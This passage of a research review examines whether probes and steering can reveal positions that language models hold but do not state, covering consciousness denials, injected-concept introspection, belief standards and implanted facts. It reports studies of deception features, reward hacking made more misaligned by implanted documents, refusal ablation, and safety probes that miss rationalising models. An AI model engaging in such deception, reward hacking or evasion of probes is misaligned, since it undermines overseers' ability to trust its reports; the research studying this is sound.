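In the control conditions, suppressing the role-play features didn't produce a single claim of experience. This result fits less well with Berg and colleagues' view that the near-identical denials in those conditions are a sign of role-play. If the features control honesty, the ordinary denials were honest. Berg and colleagues could answer that the model has something to report only after the self-focus prompt, but then its ordinary denials would not be role-play.

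Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used probes to test ordinary denials of consciousness. They trained the probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. To separate the true answer from the model's reply, they repeated the questions with system prompts that told the model to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No". Then, in eight models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, they applied the probes to questions about consciousness.

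The models said that humans are conscious and denied that they themselves are, and the probes gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. Kaiser and Enderby note that their question differs from the one Berg and colleagues asked, and they did not use the self-focus prompt. Their result also doesn't rule out that the models once represented themselves as conscious, because training may have replaced that position with a denial, which a truth probe would then classify as true.

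On the role-play reading, a model is playing a part when it claims to be conscious. Science fiction contains plenty of machines that make this claim, and the model could be continuing that kind of story. The essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* describes this reading, which its author later came to doubt. Berg and colleagues reply that, if the reading were right, amplifying role-play features should produce more claims of consciousness, but it produced fewer.

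*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) responds that the model may reproduce how people describe themselves in its training data without representing this as a performance, a possibility Berg and colleagues list among their limitations. Features for deception and role-play would then not be involved in the model's claims of consciousness. This would explain why suppressing those features doesn't stop the claims, but not why amplifying them does.

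Amplifying a deception feature may simply make the model write about fakery. In one amplified answer, the model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it called its words a fabrication. A text about a fake mind will probably deny that the mind is real, so if steering only introduced this topic, the denials would be little evidence of whether the model was being honest.

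Suppression may also make the model more likely to agree in general, since the sample answers mostly affirm with "Yes" under suppression and begin with denials under amplification. The model made no claims of experience after the control prompts, which counts against a push towards yes in every context, although zero in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. Reversing the question, for example by asking whether the model lacks subjective experience, would test this directly. Kaiser and Enderby used such negated questions, and asked the same things about humans and about language models in general.

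Suppressing the features might also weaken the effect of the model's training against certain outputs. Berg and colleagues checked this with prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. With the features suppressed, average ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, so suppression did not generally make the model produce restricted content. It could still have weakened the effect of training specific to claims about the self. They say that ruling this out would require testing base models, which they did not do.

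Even if one of these readings were confirmed, the steering result wouldn't show that the model's self-report depends on the state it describes. *Who Put the I in AI?* points out that when steering a representation changes a self-report, this shows only that the report depends on that representation.

### Introspective signals that weaken in the last layers

Researchers can't check a model's claims of consciousness, but they can inject a concept into its activations and ask whether it detects anything. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model towards a concept, such as death, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. Then they switched the steering off and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

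They used the logit lens to follow the answer through the network. This method applies the model's final matrix to the activations of an earlier layer to roughly estimate which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" at the output was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. A difference between the two cases appeared at about layer 48 of 64, was largest around layers 58 to 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Adding a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer could access its own earlier states raised the output probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

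Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also ran controls that the consciousness experiments lack. Injections changed the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the question about injections. But injections changed the answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may come from uncertainty. With the best prompt, the model picked out several of the nine concepts from a list well above chance, but it never identified cats or bread.

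The late drop looks as if the model computes an answer but doesn't output it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three untested explanations. Post-training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities. Pretraining text may contain few such claims, or may describe AI assistants as unable to introspect. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no".

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, provide some evidence for the first explanation. In Gemma 3 27B, they found features that promote "No" as the default answer to this kind of question, and earlier features that respond to an injection and switch the default off. Ablating the refusal direction raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether similar features cause the late drop in Qwen.

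Ablation brought out an ability that post-training had created, rather than restoring one that training had suppressed. The base version of Gemma 3 27B produced reports of an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40–42% of trials with one, so its reports did not distinguish the two. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation.

The claims in Kim and colleagues' ablated models could have a similar origin. The base model's result also shows why asking a base model whether it is conscious would not be enough. It may say yes as readily as it reports injections that never happened, so researchers would also need to ask it whether televisions and stones are conscious.

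The introspection results vary between models. The late drop also appeared in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but Llama's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% with the document that had helped the smaller Qwen. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a failed attempt to reproduce earlier findings from Claude models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Lederman and Mahowald that found a signal in the intermediate layers of the same 405B model, which was then suppressed in late layers. The two results are compatible if the signal rarely reaches the model's answers.

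Lederman and Mahowald also argue that reading the injected concept from later activations shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model has recognised them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Researchers could still use their method to study denials of consciousness, by taking the same layer-by-layer readings while a model answers whether it is conscious and whether a television is. If "yes" rose in the middle layers and fell in the last ones for both questions, the late layers would be weakening agreement in general rather than a claim about the model itself.

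## What separates a decodable position from an endorsed one

Even if a probe decoded a clear "yes" from the middle layers of a model that answers "no", this would not show that the model accepts the claim, because a model has to represent a claim in order to deny it, quote it or summarise it neutrally. Suppose a probe detects perfectly whether a passage argues for rent control. A user asks two models, one that supports rent control and one that opposes it, to set out the tenants' case for it. The probe correctly outputs "for" on both passages, so the position is decodable in both models even though only one endorses it.

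A model endorses a position if it treats the position as its own answer in what it states, infers and does. If the model has been trained not to state the position, evidence of endorsement has to come from its inferences and actions.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling a representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They are looking for a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Each requirement is a matter of degree. They had mainly factual claims in mind, and some of the requirements carry over to contested questions better than others.

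Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right where the model should know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. This test needs settled facts, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Most political questions can't be included for the same reason.

A researcher can instead fit a truth probe on settled facts and apply it to contested claims, as Kozlowski and colleagues did. But other properties coincide with truth on settled facts. "Accepted by most educated people" picks out nearly the same facts as "true", so accuracy on settled facts would not show which property a probe had learned. On rent control, a probe that had learned the first would return the majority position of educated people. Earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein exposed one such coincidence. Probes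 that scored over 80% on common facts fell to 40–60% when the test included negated sentences.

Coherence means that a probe's readings are consistent with one another. If a probe gives 0.8 for "cities should control rents", it should give about 0.2 for the negation, about 0.8 for a rewording, and no more than 0.8 for "cities should control rents and raise taxes". This requirement carries over best because we can check it without knowing the right answer. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but coherent readings for the two possibilities should still add up to about 1.

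But many things besides the model's own position are coherent. Suppose every voter in a group takes a side on every question and never contradicts themselves. If 80% support a policy, then 20% oppose it, and at most 80% support both it and a second policy. A probe that reads the group's level of support for each policy would pass every coherence test.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. On contested questions, the method should consistently separate claims the model accepts from claims it rejects, whichever side they favour. A direction that separates left from right on every topic is also uniform, but it may only describe speakers, not what the model accepts. Uniformity also matters when a truth probe trained on factual claims is applied to contested ones, because the results are informative only if the model encodes acceptance and rejection in the same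 way for both.

The evidence on this is mixed. Kozlowski and colleagues' probes carried over from uncontroversial examples to contested claims, but Herrmann and Levinstein cite a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. They call this weak evidence against uniformity and expect better methods to find more of it.

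Use means that the representation plays the role of a belief in producing the model's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this by intervention. For example, a user about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the representation.

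The umbrella test works because the newspaper is a worse answer. On a contested question, people may not agree on which answer is worse, so the researcher has to decide in advance which conclusions go with the position. A model that endorses rent control might rank it above a building subsidy in a plan for a city, and reversing the representation should then reverse the ranking. This test could still mislead if the ranking reflects a prediction of what the user wants.

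### A looser standard

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model, but acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation. On the interpretationist view, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming it is rational and has that belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) built a test on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, working out who the werewolf is in a game with hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

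For every case, they asked for 16 outputs, including a probability, a rating and several decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict all of them. For a yes/no decision, the formula is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z))

and α and β depend on the decision. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, for example, the model recommends screening 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is 1/3, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5.

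Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for the weaker models. In the best models, the probability a model gave when simply asked for one had over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of outputs. These models could therefore report their degree of belief quite well when nothing discouraged them.

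This standard is attractive for studying suppression because it doesn't require access to activations or an assumption about directions. A model that won't take a side on rent control may still make forecasts and recommendations, and a single number might explain them. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because the models' behaviour offered too little evidence. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that reason, at least for capable models making decisions about facts.

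Each of Smolin and Wilder's cases has a fact behind it, such as whether the patient has kidney disease. A researcher could fit one number to a model's choices about abortion, but the number would not refer to any such fact. The method also requires the model to give answers. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could parse all 16 outputs, which was 63% of the werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. With a model trained to be neutral, this rule could exclude the questions that matter.

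A position may also belong to one run of the model rather than to its weights. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation within a case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. If contested questions behave similarly, a researcher would need to repeat the whole conversation, not just the final question, to find a stable position.

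### The case against attributing positions

Some critics deny that language models have beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people still track the truth in some areas. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict.

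This reply is convincing for facts but weaker for contested positions. Representing that Paris is in France helps a model predict nearly every text on the subject. People who write about abortion disagree, so it helps to represent which side an author is on. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for representing many people's positions, but not obviously for having one of its own. The base Llama in Tam's experiments produced many voices, as we'd expect.

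Post-training teaches the model to answer as a single assistant, which is a better candidate than the base model for something that could hold a position. But if the assistant is the holder, the base model's answer isn't necessarily the position that was suppressed, because the assistant may never have accepted that answer. The assistant could still endorse a position, but the burden of proof is on the researcher who attributes one to it.

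Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models have beliefs. To study suppression, we mainly need to know whether the same internal state guides a model's conclusions across many tasks, and experiments can answer that even if we don't call the state a belief.

### When a probe and the output disagree

A probe and a model's output can disagree for reasons other than concealment. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu et al., 2023) sorts such disagreements on factual questions in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, into three kinds. In confabulation, the output is confident although the probe is uncertain. In deception, the probe is confident of the right answer and the output is confident of the wrong one. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the output is more accurate on others.

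The probes did better than the outputs mostly because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers. Suppose the right answer is yes, and the probe gives it 55% while the output gives it 30%. The probe counts as right and the output as wrong, but 55% is hardly a sign of concealed knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different routes to a prediction inside the model, and only a few to "deception." Even those few are identified by a pattern of confidence, which doesn't establish an intent to mislead.

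A study of suppressed positions should therefore report the probe's confidence as well as its classification. If the readings on 40 policies cluster around 0.55, they may match the base model on most policies without showing a firm position on any.

Later work found that the gap between what a model encodes and what it writes is common. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one ranks higher. Two correct and five incorrect answers make ten pairs, so ranking eight of them correctly gives a score of 0.8. Across three open-weight models, scores computed from internal states exceeded scores computed from outputs by a relative average of 40%. Sometimes the ranking from a model's internal states was correct for every pair, but the model never wrote a correct answer to the question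 in 1,000 attempts.

These were general factual questions, which developers want models to answer. The gap also appears to extend beyond facts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes with models' explicit answers about which external capabilities a query requires, where there is also nothing obvious to conceal. To attribute such a gap to suppression, a researcher would need to show that it is larger on the suppressed questions than on similar questions that training did not target.

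*LUMOS* (2026) adds that studies of this gap rarely check what was in the model's training data. For positions, this check could help interpret a probe's reading. If nearly all the training text about an obscure policy opposes it, a reading of "against" may show only what the model predicts such texts will contain. A reading that differs from the balance of the training text would be harder to explain this way.

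### When training replaces a position

In the disagreements so far, a probe found something missing from the output. Training can also change what the model accepts, and then the probe and the output should agree. The best-studied examples are the facts implanted by Slocum and colleagues, which a truth probe mostly classified as true, except for the most absurd ones.

For a harder test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained an "adversarial" probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects, including the implanted falsehoods, and tested it on the remaining one. This probe had a good chance of finding any single direction that still marked implanted falsehoods as false.

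The adversarial probe detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. It missed every invented event dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated before then. It detected claims that contradicted basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. However, a model can use a claim in one setting and reject it in another. In separate behavioural tests, a larger Llama implanted with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

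Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may distinguish an implanted fact without the model disbelieving it. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that one adversarial probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected traces of the documents' style. They had included implanted true facts to prevent this, but such traces are hard to exclude.

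All of these claims were factual, and Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test normative beliefs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) came closer to a contested position by implanting a favourable judgement of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score). They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described the practice favourably, kept to that view in debates, and rated its own hacks more positively.

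Next they used reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, which taught the model to hack. Earlier research had found that models that learn to hack often behave worse in general, but that a system prompt calling hacking acceptable prevents this. If the documents had replaced the model's judgement, they should have prevented it too. Instead, misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55 in four runs) than with neither the documents nor such a prompt (0.25 to 0.36 in five runs).

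The documents had already raised the score on one evaluation before the reinforcement learning, but the difference between the groups remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that evaluation. When they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and consequentialist ethics, the effects of later training did spread in the expected direction. They conclude that the documents could add an association but failed to override an old one, and they suspect that the documents also strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour. They tested only one model and one training environment, and more documents might have worked better.

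This suggests that after neutrality training, a model can state a new position consistently while an old association still affects how it learns. A researcher could test for this without a probe by taking a model trained to be neutral and a model that was always balanced, training both on the same related subject, and comparing what else changes. If only the first model drifts back towards its old positions, the neutral answers probably did not replace them.

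Even the standard tests of belief can give conflicting results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes early experiments in which implanted beliefs appeared reliably in answers to direct questions but often failed to affect later tasks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the more general point that checking an implanted belief takes essentially the same methods as checking an ordinary one. Knowing which documents a model was trained on doesn't tell researchers whether it accepted the implanted claim or is playing a role.

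Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. After training on ten thousand claims, the share of answers that relied on a new false claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. They looked for signs of disbelief directly by using a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers.

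In the original model, these words appeared much more when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. In the trained model, a false claim in the marked part gave an internal reading similar to a true one's. But the trained model gave up such claims under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim. The internal reading therefore suggested deeper acceptance of the claim than the robustness test did.

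Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on the original model, so it could also have missed a sign of falsehood that training had moved or weakened. False claims outside the marked part also produced weaker signs of falsehood in the trained model than in the original, so training may have weakened the signal in general. A general weakening doesn't explain the whole result, since the effect was much stronger inside the marked part.

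They then rewarded the model for using the claims without mentioning their source, and they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. Similarly, once training has rewarded a model for balanced answers, those answers are weak evidence that its judgement is balanced.

### What a silent probe can mean

Suppose a probe for acceptance gives a claim 0.9 in the original model but a lower score after the model is trained not to state it. Training may have changed the model's position or erased the representation, or the probe may be poor. If the probe now gives 0.1 for the claim and 0.9 for its negation, and still reads other claims correctly, a change of position is the most likely explanation.

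Readings near 0.5 for both a claim and its negation are hard to interpret. The researcher should first apply the same probe to claims that the suppressed model still openly accepts or rejects. If those readings are also near 0.5, the probe no longer works on this model and the original readings are uninformative. If the probe reads those claims well, the original readings could still reflect a balanced judgement, an erased position, or a position that a linear probe can't read.

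Behaviour could help show whether a model endorses a position that a probe can decode. A model that considers the question balanced should rate the best arguments on each side as about equally strong across many wordings. If its ratings change with the wording, it probably has no settled judgement. A probe that detects nothing also gives no reassurance about the model's motives. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes which look for inner conflict can miss models trained to rationalise what they do.

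### Evidence that would support endorsement

A good case for endorsement would start with a direction that separates what the model accepts from what it rejects across many topics and phrasings. The direction should give the same reading when a question changes from "should cities control rents?" to "would you vote against a rent cap?", even though the answer changes from yes to no. It should also work both for claims the left favours and for claims the right favours. These results would make it unlikely that the direction tracks subject or wording, but it could still represent what some group of people thinks.

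An endorsed position should also affect conclusions that the suppression training did not cover. Slocum and colleagues' tests are a useful template. To see whether Llama had accepted that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both answers depend on the baking temperature, although the researchers did not ask for it.

A similar test for a position could use an invented policy, such as a levy on ships entering a harbour. The researcher teaches two copies of a model the same facts about the levy, but teaches only one of them that towns should replace it with a flat fee. Both copies then learn to answer neutrally when someone asks about the levy. Afterwards, the researcher asks each copy to draft budgets for 40 invented towns, a task absent from the neutrality training, and counts how many budgets use the flat fee. The numbers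 here are made up:

| Model | Budgets with the flat fee, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Copy that learned the position | 31 |
| The same copy, acceptance direction ablated | 21 |
| The same copy, random direction ablated | 30 |
| Copy that never learned the position | 20 |

The two copies differ by 11 budgets, or about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Both copies have the same factual information, so the difference must come from the position or from some other trace of learning it. Ablating the acceptance direction removes nearly all of the difference and ablating a random direction doesn't, which suggests that the model was using the position to draft the budgets. If both copies had chosen the flat fee equally often, the result would be less informative, because neutrality training might have carried over to the budgets.

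Finally, the copy that learned the position should need less steering to state it than the copy that didn't. A lower threshold would be much stronger evidence if the researcher steered along the direction whose ablation changed the budgets. That direction affects which fee the model chooses for a town, which a tendency to produce familiar phrases about the levy wouldn't explain. The researcher should run all these tests with no assigned role, then repeat them with several roles. If the reading, the budgets and the steering threshold all change with the role, the position belongs to the role. If they stay much the same, the default assistant is a reasonable candidate for the one that endorses it.
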